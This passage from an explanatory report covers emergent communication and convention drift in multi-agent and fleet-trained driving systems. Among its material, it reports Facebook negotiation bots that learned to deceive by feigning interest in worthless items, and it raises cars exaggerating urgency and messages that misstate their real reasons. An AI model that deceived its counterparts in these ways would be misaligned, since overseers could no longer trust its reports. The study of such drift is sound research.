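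The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped some experiments and rewarded the bots for using English properly. In July 2017, news outlets reported that alarmed researchers had shut the bots down for inventing a secret language. Mike Lewis, the study's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and no shutdown. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, explained that a bot using the code might repeat a word five times to ask for five of an item.

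Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far drift can go. One agent translated French sentences into English, and a second translated the English into German. The reward depended only on the German. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.18 | 16.30 |
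| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training only the second agent achieved about three-quarters of the gain in German, with no drift because the first agent kept translating as before. When both agents learned, the German improved a little more, but the English score fell by more than half.

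A reward for fluency helped, but agents can still use fluent English as a code. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces a sentence about democracy to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". Grounding, here by rewarding messages that fit a picture of the scene, ties words more closely to their usual meaning. Cars would instead check messages against sensor data. The extra rewards also improved the German, so at least in this game there was no trade-off between clear English and success.

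In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages. Repeating this cycle reduced language drift and improved task performance.

Some drift is easy to spot because the grammar breaks down or words acquire strange meanings. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) also describes pragmatic drift, in which speaker and listener adapt to each other until the speaker relies on an interpretation that a person would not share. For example, a car might truthfully report that it is slowing for a junction, and other cars might learn to treat the report as permission to cut in. Someone reading the log would see an accurate report but would not realize that it also gave permission.

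*Verifiable Semantics* proposes testing words before agents rely on them. The agents judge the same events, and a term passes if they disagree about it rarely enough. They then base decisions only on terms that pass, and repeat the test later to detect drift. This cut disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Two companies could run such a test by having their software label which cars were "yielding" in the same recordings of junctions. But agents can agree on a meaning that no human shares, so people would have to judge the same events too.

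Grounding can also help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In 2025, Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to describe their observations in language that people had defined. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), these agents worked better with new partners, and with people, than agents that had invented their own codes.

### Formats that agents write themselves

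Language-model agents can also agree on a message format openly. Agora, a system that Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, lets them do so in these steps:

1. Agents that have never dealt with each other start in ordinary language.
2. If they expect to repeat an exchange, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the message format and what each part means.
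3. Later messages include the document's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text.
4. The receiver uses the hash to find a program for that format. If it has none, its language model handles the message.
5. If such messages become frequent, the language model writes a program to handle them.
6. If a program fails, the agents return to ordinary language.

The agent protocol Agora is designed to use the slow and costly language model as rarely as possible. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of agent protocols, concludes that Agora makes repeated exchanges cheaper while leaving agents free to handle new ones. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents and report that protocols emerged without human intervention.

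Agents can pass on protocol documents, so a format that two of them devised could spread through a population and become a convention. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which one agent proposes formats, the other accepts or declines, and both save the result. It does not settle what would motivate agents to publish their formats or how a population would choose among those formats.

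Neither scheme is specific to vehicles. If cars used one, matching hashes would guarantee that they had the same document but not that they interpreted it the same way. Suppose the document includes a field for "distance to the junction". One car's program might measure from the front bumper and another's from the sensor on the roof, a metre or two further back. Each program would look correct when tested alone. But an engineer can read and correct the document, unlike a vector code.

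### Should vehicles speak natural language?

Gao and colleagues argue that natural language should be the main medium between vehicles. For example, a car could report that it is slowing down because a cyclist on the right looks unsteady. That sentence conveys a hazard, an intention and a reason in less than 100 bytes, whereas the equivalent sensor data would run to megabytes. Any car with a suitable language model could interpret it, whoever built the car, and so could a human driver or a remote operator. Vectors lack these advantages. In most research on cooperative driving, cars share what they perceive but not what they intend to do.

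Communicating in language is slow because language models take a long time to run, as the long negotiations in CoLMIN showed. The radio link is much faster. At 3 megabits per second, the lowest rate that Gao and colleagues list, 100 bytes take about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and the delays they quote range from 1 to 100 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues argue that the delay comes from using a language model, not from language as a medium, and that models will get faster. This is a fair point for cars that already use a language model to plan, but a car can interpret a numeric message without one. A very small vocabulary, such as the "hold" and "go" messages in CoopReflect, a system for learning shared rules from a fleet's logs, would also be quicker.

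Another objection is that words like "nearby" are vague. Gao and colleagues answer that messages can include figures, as in "braking to stop 10 metres before the junction", and that many warnings don't need precision. Their example is a warning about a pedestrian in front of a black SUV, ahead and to the right, which is enough to make a car slow down unless there are two black SUVs. They also accept that cars might send coordinates alongside the words.

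*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that a sentence preserves only part of a language model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The receiver has to guess the rest, and errors can build up over several turns. This matters if agents need to share everything they have computed. But two cars at a junction mostly need to agree on which goes first, and a short sentence is enough for that.

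Security is a harder problem, because anyone with a transmitter can try to give instructions to cars that respond to plain language. Gao and colleagues suggest that cars imitate people, who obey a police officer but not a five-year-old, and leave the method to later research.

A readable message may not match the vehicle's real reasons. Facebook's negotiation bots showed a similar problem, although they didn't control vehicles. Some feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this, and Facebook's announcement described it as a tactic the bot had discovered while pursuing its goals. People in the training data were generally honest, but the bots' reward depended only on the deal. Cars rewarded for short journeys could similarly learn to exaggerate their urgency in clear English.

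A message can also be misleading without any such incentive. In CoLMDriver, the network that plots a car's path responds to the car's map of its surroundings as well as to the agreed intention. If a car announces that it is yielding because the other car arrived first, that reason may be plausible but not what made it slow down. An engineer can use the car's recorded speed to check whether it yielded. To check the reason, the engineer would have to rerun the scene with the arrival order reversed and see whether the car still yields.

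Almost all the evidence on language between vehicles comes from simulation. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 400 publications, found that coordination based on large pretrained models still lacks verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

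## How does a fleet turn its own logs into shared rules?

Cars can share a habit without exchanging messages. An operator can record what happens to its cars, train a new policy on some of the recordings and install it in every vehicle. The whole fleet then has whatever habits the training produced.

### Waymo's two loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop, in which the driving policy practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning, and an outer loop that starts from real trips:

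1. A program called the Critic searches the fleet's driving logs and flags driving that fell short.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, which become training data.
3. The retrained policy drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks that the faults are gone.
4. If the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, the new policy goes out to the cars.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that riders and local communities also report problems, and that automatic labelling programs sort the data before training. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a safety-relevant update must meet twelve acceptance criteria before release.

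Suppose two Waymo cars meet on the narrow street and both wait for ten seconds. The Critic would probably flag the delay, and in the improved version one car would go sooner. But the Critic assesses driving for qualities such as safety, legality, smoothness and comfort, and where the law doesn't settle priority, these may be equally good whichever car goes first. If the process that generates alternatives tends to favour, say, the uphill car, the fleet could acquire a convention that nobody chose. Such encounters would then go smoothly, so the Critic would be unlikely to flag them.

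Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The driving policy, the simulator and the Critic all come from one large model, so if that model represents a habit as normal driving, all three might do the same. A separate checker in each car tests planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws. It should stop many illegal habits but would allow legal ones that stay within those physical limits.

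### Do the cars learn on the road?

Waymo says a new policy reaches its cars only after testing. A car that got stuck on Monday will drive the same way on Tuesday unless it receives a new release overnight. Maps are a partial exception, because Waymo updates them continuously and its cars use them as an extra input.

Tesla's early statements sounded more as if its cars learned on the road. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reported that Elon Musk described Autopilot at a 2015 event as constantly learning and improving. A radar update the next year shows more clearly what this involved. Radar could mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for an obstacle, so Tesla had its cars record where such objects were. Each car compared the moments when it would have braked with what its driver did and uploaded the result, according to ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot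 radar will now learn from human drivers*. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla added it to a shared list of objects at known locations. The cars did not behave differently at first because they were only gathering data (Fortune, 2016).

That list was a shared rule made from logs, but it wasn't a convention, because a bridge is harmless whatever other cars expect. Human drivers also supplied the right answer each time. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla later described a broader version called shadow mode. Self-driving features run in the background without controlling the car, and Tesla compares their choices with the driver's.

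Tesla still emphasises imitation. Its *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, describes the company's supervised driver-assistance system as a neural network that imitates good human driving. The document lists obeying traffic rules and keeping a safe distance among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. According to Teslarati's report on a talk by Tesla's AI chief, the worldwide fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, and software selects the most valuable samples for training.

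A release may not reach every car of a brand. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved Tesla's system for the Netherlands, points out that European and American Teslas use different software versions. One company's cars could therefore follow different conventions on different continents.

A single policy can also be trained on both human driving and simulated practice. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes self-driving trucks trained on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and in simulated traffic where the other vehicles also learn by self-play. PlusAI reports that yielding to merging vehicles emerged without anyone coding it. Its engineers might make 60% of the simulated vehicles change lanes at the same time to create difficult situations. As at Waymo, a separate safety layer checks the truck's planned paths.

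### Cars that discuss their failures

These companies publish little about what their cars learn from particular encounters. The lessons in one academic system are easier to examine because they are written in English. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents drive in the CARLA simulator, discuss their failures and use the agreed strategy in later drives. The lessons are added to each agent's instructions without changing the model itself.

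The researchers built six scenarios. In three, one vehicle, such as a stopped truck with a view of the oncoming lane, can see a danger that another can't. In the other three, the vehicles' plans conflict, as when one wants to merge into traffic. Every half-second of simulated time, each agent received a written description of what its sensors could detect, along with recent messages. It replied with a driving command and a message in English. A vehicle scored 1 for finishing its task in time, lost 1 for a collision and got 0 for running out of time. The aim was to maximise the group's total.

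When poor cooperation caused a failure, the agents held a debriefing:

1. The simulator reported what had gone wrong, for example that two cars had collided after two seconds.
2. Each agent drew four moments from its own log, with a strong preference for those that mattered. Half a second before a collision that its own action had helped to cause, with another agent present, a moment had a weight of 20.5. An uneventful moment alone had a weight of 1.
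3. One agent proposed a strategy for the whole group, and the others commented and revised it in turn.
4. Each agent wrote its own summary of what it had learned and how it would cooperate.

If one agent was solely at fault, it reflected alone. The agents did not discuss successful drives, so, like Waymo's Critic, they focused on what had gone wrong.

Training lasted up to 60 drives per scenario. The table shows success rates in the accident-prone versions of the scenarios, from 90 test drives each. The silent methods included agents that learned from their own mistakes but sent no messages.

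| | Talking, before learning | Best silent method | Talking, after debriefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, with a truck as lookout | 4.4% | 4.4% | 94.4% |
| Another car runs a red light | 38.9% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Left turn with a blocked view | 14.4% | 35.6% | 92.2% |
| Overtaking, negotiated with an oncoming car | 11.7% | 36.7% | 95.6% |
| Merging onto a highway | 32.8% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| Leaving a highway | 46.7% | 67.2% | 81.1% |

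Talking alone was not enough, because before learning, the agents often sent unhelpful messages or did not act on sensible ones. They ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a newer model might need less training.

The success rates may overstate what a typical training run achieves. Lessons sometimes became corrupted during training, and the researchers allowed up to three restarts if the agents had not managed 20 successes in a row. They allowed the same for the other learning methods, so the comparison is fair.

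### What the agents agreed on

For merging, the agents agreed that the joining car announces itself, and the car on the highway acknowledges the message and slows to open a gap. For the left turn, they agreed that the truck tells the oncoming car to yield, although that car would normally have priority. The oncoming car also seems unable to receive messages in this scenario, so it would not know about the rule the agents had made for it.

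Cui and colleagues found that the models had trouble with complex messages written by other models, even when these resembled ordinary English, and that the agents eventually switched to short ones. In one run of the lookout scenario, the truck sent "hold" while the gap was unsafe and "go" once it was safe. This closely resembles the game with the lorry and the two lamps, except that the words already had suitable meanings, so this code was much more likely than its opposite.

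### When silence worked better

When leaving the highway, agents that talked without debriefing succeeded less often than silent agents using the same method. Agents that had learned nothing succeeded 46.7% of the time when talking and 66.1% when silent. For agents that reflected alone on their mistakes, the rates were 45.6% and 67.2%. In merging, talking helped agents that had learned nothing but slightly lowered the success rates of both methods in which agents learned alone.

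When the researchers placed the merging cars at random instead of setting up a likely accident, debriefed agents succeeded 75.5% of the time and crashed in nearly all the other cases, while silent agents that stored corrections to their own past actions succeeded 91.1% of the time. Results varied widely between the three training runs, so the ranking could change with more runs.

Cui and colleagues suspect that poorly learned messages add noise. Only one agent could speak at a time in the negotiation scenarios, which may also have contributed, because a gap in traffic can close while a car waits for a reply.

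### From one team to a fleet

The debriefed agents learned a separate strategy for each scenario, but a fleet needs software that handles all of them. Cui and colleagues tried two ways to combine the lessons. In the first, they pooled the most successful lessons in a shared memory, and each car looked up the ones that best matched its situation. Success rates in the accident-prone scenarios ranged from 82.8% to 100%.

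They also used distillation, training a much smaller model, DistilGPT2, to imitate the debriefed agents' decisions in successful drives. The small model succeeded in 83.3% to 100% of accident-prone drives and made each decision in less than half a second, compared with about ten seconds for the original agents. But in a safe version of the lookout scenario, where nothing prevented it from overtaking, it succeeded only 14.4% of the time because it had become too cautious and usually ran out of time. The original agents had succeeded in nearly all the safe drives, so the habit of waiting seems to have grown stronger in the smaller model.

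Cui and colleagues report no test that paired agents from separately trained teams. Pooling the lessons doesn't provide such a test, because every car then uses the same memory, and the cars that run a distilled model all run the same one.

The published strategies suggest how such a pairing could fail. In the run that produced "hold" and "go", the overtaking car is told to expect a "go" before it pulls out. In another run of the same scenario, the truck is told to warn of traffic but has no set message for a clear road. Paired with that truck, a car from the first run might wait for a "go" that never comes. A language model might work out from context that the road is clear, but someone would have to test that.

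### When a policy changes its own data

A fleet's driving changes the traffic that its cars record. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback and calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts by sending drivers onto other roads.

One of their examples, a biased coin, fits the narrow street. Suppose that without any robotaxis, oncoming drivers give way 60% of the time to a car going uphill and 40% of the time to a car going downhill. The human lean is then μ = 0.1 either side of one half. A robotaxi predicts a lean of θ and drives accordingly, more boldly uphill and more timidly downhill. Other drivers respond, which changes the real lean to

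μ + *ε*θ

where *ε* measures how strongly they respond. Each new release learns the lean in the latest logs. With *ε* = 0.2, a policy that starts from the human lean of 0.1 produces a lean of 0.12. The next release learns 0.12 and produces 0.124, and the sequence settles at

μ/(1 − *ε*) = 0.125

Oncoming drivers now give way to an uphill car 62.5% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues would call the fleet's policy performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces returns the same policy. Judged by the fleet's own logs, the policy looks perfect, since its predictions match them exactly.

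A different policy has the lowest prediction error. Its lean is μ/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.167, which overstates how often drivers give way uphill. The exaggeration makes drivers behave more regularly, which reduces prediction error by more than the exaggeration adds. An operator that compared policies by how well they predicted the surrounding traffic could therefore end up favouring one that changes how other drivers behave.

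Retraining does not always settle on one way of driving. If human drivers did the opposite of what robotaxis expected, whether that was yielding or standing firm, each release would learn the opposite of the last, and the fleet would alternate between bold and timid driving. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss, which measures prediction error, has a suitable shape. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

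Neural networks do not generally meet the condition on the loss, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. The theory also assumes that releasing the same policy twice produces the same traffic both times. This is harder to meet on real roads because people get used to robotaxis and rival companies update their own software.

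A stable policy can also be a bad one. It must lie close to the best policy if the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples of other losses for which the two are arbitrarily far apart. In one example, methods that look for a stable point find the worst available model. Similarly, cars in Young's model could settle on the worse way of merging, and no car would gain by switching alone.

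### A toy model of drift

The arithmetic is simpler if a fleet learns partly from encounters between its own cars. The following illustrative model uses invented numbers and does not describe any real fleet.

Let *b* be how often the fleet's cars show some habit, such as letting the uphill car go first, and let *h* be the human rate. In a share *m* of the logged encounters, all the cars belong to the fleet. The rest show the human rate. Each cycle of selection and training also adds a small push *d* to what the fleet's own encounters teach, perhaps because the Critic slightly prefers one outcome. The next release then has the rate

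*b*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *m*)*h* + *m*(*b* + *d*)

The habit stops changing when *b*ₙₑₓₜ equals *b*, which gives

*b* = *h* + *md*/(1 − *m*)

With a push of 0.02, or two percentage points per cycle, the results are:

| Share of fleet-only encounters (*m*) | Final gap from the human rate | Releases to cover 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 22 |

When *m* is 0.1, encounters with humans correct nearly all of each push before the next one. When *m* is 0.9, the pushes build up, and a human rate of 60% becomes a fleet rate of 78%. Each release raises the rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so an engineer who compared each release only with the one before might not notice the trend. At *m* = 0.99, the formula gives a gap of nearly 2 between the fleet and human rates, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. The habit would instead become universal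 after 23 releases.

The closest published result, in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), has much the same form. The paper studies models that retrain on a growing mixture of human examples and their own past output. It proves that if each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias never exceeds δ divided by the human share of the new examples. If people supply a tenth of the new examples and δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.2, slightly above the toy model's 0.18.

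### What the toy model assumes

If the direction of the push varied at random from cycle to cycle, the habit's frequency would fluctuate around the human rate instead of moving steadily away from it. If the push favoured whichever habit was already more common, the fleet could move towards a uniform rule, as the naming-game populations did.

Taori and Hashimoto describe one way a model can exaggerate a majority in its data. In their example, a data set contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label labels everyone a nurse, while a model that picks labels at random in the same proportions as the data leaves the balance unchanged. Similarly, if human drivers give way two-thirds of the time for no visible reason, a driving policy that always takes the most likely action gives way every time. In one of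 their image-labelling experiments, retraining made the model both more accurate and more biased, so a rising accuracy score would not have revealed the growing bias.

The model also assumes that human drivers don't change. If they moved halfway towards the fleet's habit, encounters with them would hold the fleet back only half as much, and the gap at *m* = 0.9 would double to 0.36. Speed is a plausible example. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. It reports that when the system did so at high speeds, it drove no faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 98% of sampled cases. If many of those vehicles ran the same software, the fleet would partly be matching its own speed, even without any retraining.

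*m* is hard to estimate for a real fleet. Waymo reports that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage, but most of the vehicles its cars meet still have human drivers. If *m* counts only encounters between Waymos, it is probably low on ordinary streets and high at depot gates, so drift could begin in places like depots. But if a policy copied the fleet's past driving, every driverless trip would count as the fleet's own data, including trips among human drivers. Waymo's outer loop instead trains on improved alternatives to flagged driving, so how the company chooses those improvements may matter more than the mileage.

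### Choosing the data

Research on image and text generators suggests that selection can have a much stronger effect than a small constant push. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studied models that retrain on their own output after someone picks the best samples. If the models use no other data, they converge on whatever the selection rewards most, and the variation in reward among their outputs disappears.

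Suppose a fleet's encounters are split evenly between "uphill first" and "downhill first", and the selection process keeps "uphill first" encounters at twice the rate of the others. If the fleet trains only on the selected encounters, the odds of "uphill first" double with every release and reach 1,024:1 after ten. If half of every training set instead comes from human drivers who have no preference, the share of "uphill first" encounters settles at about 64%. The human data prevent a uniform rule but do not bring the fleet back to the human rate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which real data keep the model from straying too far, but the loop no longer settles at the real distribution once people select the samples by preference.

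The loop is often meant to select some driving habits over others. Waymo would not want its cars to return to running red lights as often as human drivers do. But selection can also favour habits for reasons unrelated to safety, and the loop amplifies those habits too.

An operator could include an archive of human driving in every training set, but how well this works depends on the archive's share of the data. In the toy model, the gap stays at 0.02 if the archive always makes up half of the training data and the rest comes from fleet-only encounters. If the archive has a fixed size and each release adds as much fleet data as the archive contains, the archive's share falls to 10% after nine releases, when the gap is about 0.04, and to 1% after 99, when the gap is about 0.08. The gap keeps growing, but ever more slowly. This problem doesn't arise under Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which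 assumes fresh human examples in every round.

The operator could also make each update smaller. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes adding a penalty that slows retraining and prevents large jumps between versions. This can stop a fleet from alternating between bold and timid driving. It would do less to prevent steady drift, because small updates in the same direction can still add up to the same change. A human anchor penalises a policy for straying from a fixed model of human driving, rather than from the fleet's own last version.

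The reference can go out of date. Recordings made before robotaxis arrived show how people drove before adapting to them, but don't include new roads, new laws or other changes in how people drive. Recent recordings reflect current conditions more accurately, but the drivers in them may already be responding to the fleet.

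## What happens when a fleet meets drivers with other conventions?

While a fleet's cars mostly meet each other, nobody may notice that their driving habits have drifted, because all the cars share them. These habits matter more when the cars meet drivers with different ones, such as people, another company's cars or cars running an older release of the same software.

### Good with copies, bad with strangers

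Self-play rewards a policy only for doing well with copies of itself, so its training scores don't measure whether its rules conflict with those of drivers it hasn't trained with, as "uphill first" and "downhill first" do on the narrow street.

Cross-play is one of the two main tests for incompatible conventions. Researchers train several policies separately, often changing only the random numbers each run starts from, and then pair them with each other. Five policies give 25 pairings, of which 5 match a policy with its own copy and 20 match two different policies. If scores are clearly lower in pairings between different policies, the policies have probably learned incompatible conventions.

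In log replay, the policy drives one car in a recorded scene while every other vehicle repeats its recorded trajectory. This tests how well the policy fits in with human traffic, but the recorded drivers can't react to it.

### Other-Play

One solution is to train policies that don't rely on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of this idea. Its example is a game in which two players who can't confer each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they both score. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

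A policy trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. A second training run probably settles on a different lever. Two policies from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so their average score is 0.11.

Other-Play changes what the training maximises. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π with the highest score *J*(π, π) when paired with itself. Other-Play instead maximises

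𝔼[*J*(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. A policy that picks one of those nine now matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine. The tenth lever is the only one of its kind, so shuffling doesn't affect it, and choosing it always earns 0.9. Every training run can therefore find the same answer without having met the others.

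Hu and Lerer's team also tested their method, Other-Play, on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did very well with copies of themselves but very badly with agents trained separately. Other-Play narrowed this gap considerably.

On the narrow street, "uphill" and "downhill" are interchangeable if the score is the same whichever car goes first, so Other-Play would ignore the slope and the cars would choose at random. If making the uphill car restart on the hill lowers the score, the labels are no longer interchangeable, and separate runs could all arrive at "uphill first".

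Other-Play's drawback is that human drivers rely on arbitrary conventions. A policy that did not assume oncoming cars keep to the right would be useless in Austin. Other-Play helps separately trained policies coordinate if they were trained the same way, but to fit in with people, a policy needs some information about what people do. Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose simulated cars learned to keep left in some runs and right in others, had proposed adding to the training a small sample of behaviour from the group the policy would join.

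### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data this takes. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers, using between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings, and then froze it. This network is the human anchor. They then trained a driving policy from scratch by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training minimised this loss:

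ℒ(θ) = ℒ_PPO(θ) + λ 𝔼ₒ[*D*_KL(τ(·|*o*) ‖ π_θ(·|*o*))]

The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and falls as the policy π_θ gets better at earning reward. The second term is the anchor penalty. For each observation *o* that the policy encounters, it compares the anchor's probabilities for each action, τ(·|*o*), with the policy's own. The weight λ was 0.075. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

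*D*_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(*a*|*o*) ln[τ(*a*|*o*)/π(*a*|*o*)]

Suppose a car can only go or wait, and the anchor waits 80% of the time in some situation. The divergence is 0.19 if the policy waits 50% of the time and 3.2 if it waits 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore mild for a policy that differs somewhat from people and severe for one that almost never does what they usually do.

The anchor doesn't have to drive well. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of the replayed scenes without a fault when it drove on its own. Self-play taught the policy to reach its destination safely, and the anchor mostly influenced which of the many safe ways of driving the policy learned. That may be why so little data was enough.

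The researchers tested the policies by log replay in 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings that they had kept out of training:

| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure self-play) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
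| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds. A policy trained only by imitation on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The anchored cars' crashes were also less severe. Their at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph in 2.0% of cases, compared with 23.3% for pure self-play.

The overall success rate in the last column hardly changed with 30 minutes of data, because the anchored cars left the road about twice as often, which cancelled most of the gain.

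### Better manners or just slower?

The at-fault rate is also an imperfect measure of whether cars follow human conventions. A collision counts as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and the car was moving towards it. This rule ignores right of way, so a car that pulls out of a side road and gets hit in the side would not be at fault, while a car with priority that hits someone pulling out would be.

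Cornelisse and colleagues describe the anchored cars in their videos as more considerate. They kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. They also drove much more slowly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Cars trained by pure self-play were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the route, but only 2.4 metres to one side. With the anchor, these errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The largest difference was in pace, and slower driving would prevent some crashes even if the cars had learned nothing about who yields.

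The 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths provide a better test. In these, the at-fault rate was 4.9% for pure self-play, 2.6% with 30 minutes of human data and 2.8% with 3 hours. When a simple car-following program drove the other vehicles, so that they would brake for a car ahead, the rates were 3.8%, 2.8% and 3.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so 3 hours of human data made no clear difference when the other vehicles could brake. The advantage of human data therefore seems to depend partly on the other vehicles not reacting, though the car-following program isn't a realistic human driver either.

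### What replayed drivers can't do

Log replay penalizes a policy much more for boldness than for timidity, because the other cars repeat what their drivers did in response to the person whose car the policy now drives. If that person waited at a narrow gap while an oncoming car went through, a policy that goes instead will be hit by the oncoming car, although a real driver might have braked. If the person went first while the oncoming driver waited, a policy that waits usually loses only time, because the replayed car waits too.

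A test against replayed drivers also can't measure how well a car negotiates, because those drivers do the same thing whatever the car does. If the car creeps forward to show that it wants to go, none of them respond. A driving policy could score well by giving everyone plenty of room and still hold up traffic on a street where people expect it to take its turn.

A policy can even adapt to replayed traffic, in which the other vehicles never respond to it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault rate in replay fell to 0.2–0.3%, but the rate was 0.8–1.2% when the same policy drove all the cars, which could then respond to one another.

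The study didn't test separately trained policies with each other, so it doesn't show whether two companies that each used a human anchor would end up with compatible cars.

### Five policies that got along

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, did run cross-play. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a policy to a city where nobody has recorded human driving:

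1. A network learns to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston.
2. A program places cars and destinations on a map of the new city, such as Singapore, using its speed limits and typical traffic density.
3. Copies of the Boston policy practise there by self-play. The reward is as simple as in Cornelisse and colleagues' study, and a similar penalty discourages the policy from straying too far from the original.

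People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. In one Singapore scene, two cars running the unadapted Boston policy drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. After the policy was adapted with NOMAD, they kept left and reached their destinations. The map includes the direction of traffic, so the cars did not have to discover the local rule themselves.

NOMAD raised the success rate in Singapore from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which version from the training run the researchers chose. Most of the failures it removed had little to do with other drivers. The unadapted policy left the road in 36% of cases and ran out of time in another 20.5%, while only 3.9% involved collisions. When the researchers mirrored the map so that traffic in Singapore drove on the right, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points.

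For the cross-play test, Wang and colleagues trained five policies with different random seeds and tested all 25 pairings. They repeated this for three pairs of cities and for dozens of versions saved during training. The average success rate for policies paired with a separately trained policy was never more than half a percentage point below the average for policies paired with a copy of themselves. In one Singapore test, both averages were 94.3%.

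Wang and colleagues credit the human prior, the imitation policy that served as both starting point and anchor. It plausibly pulled all five runs towards the same human habits. One test of this explanation would be whether policies trained without the prior clash in cross-play. The researchers did train such policies, in five runs on the Singapore map. These succeeded about 99% of the time with their own copies, but their driving looked less human, scoring roughly 0.65–0.70 for realism compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. The published cross-play results cover only the policies trained with the prior.

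Another explanation is that the cars rarely came into conflict. The typical test scene contained three vehicles, and only half the vehicles were moving. In the training scenes that the program generated, a vehicle was typically 124 metres from its nearest neighbour. After NOMAD, just 0.7% of drives in Singapore involved a collision. If strangers had collided twice as often as copies, the success rate would have dropped by about 0.7 points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

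The five policies were also less independent than two companies' policies would be, because they shared the same original network, reward and map and differed only in the random numbers used in training. A stricter test would give each policy an anchor trained on a different company's recordings, and would stage conflicts like the 63 in Tartu, where cars avoided crashing without learning which car had priority.

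Success did fall when Wang and colleagues switched to log replay. They suggest that the cars had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on cooperation, which replayed drivers don't offer. The drop could mean that human conventions differ from the policy's, or only that the replayed vehicles couldn't respond. The cross-play result fits the second reading, since unfamiliar partners that could respond did not reduce success.

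The realism score compares speeds, distances and positions with those of human drivers, but does not directly measure signals, horn use or courtesy gestures. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things a map doesn't capture.

### Standoffs in Austin

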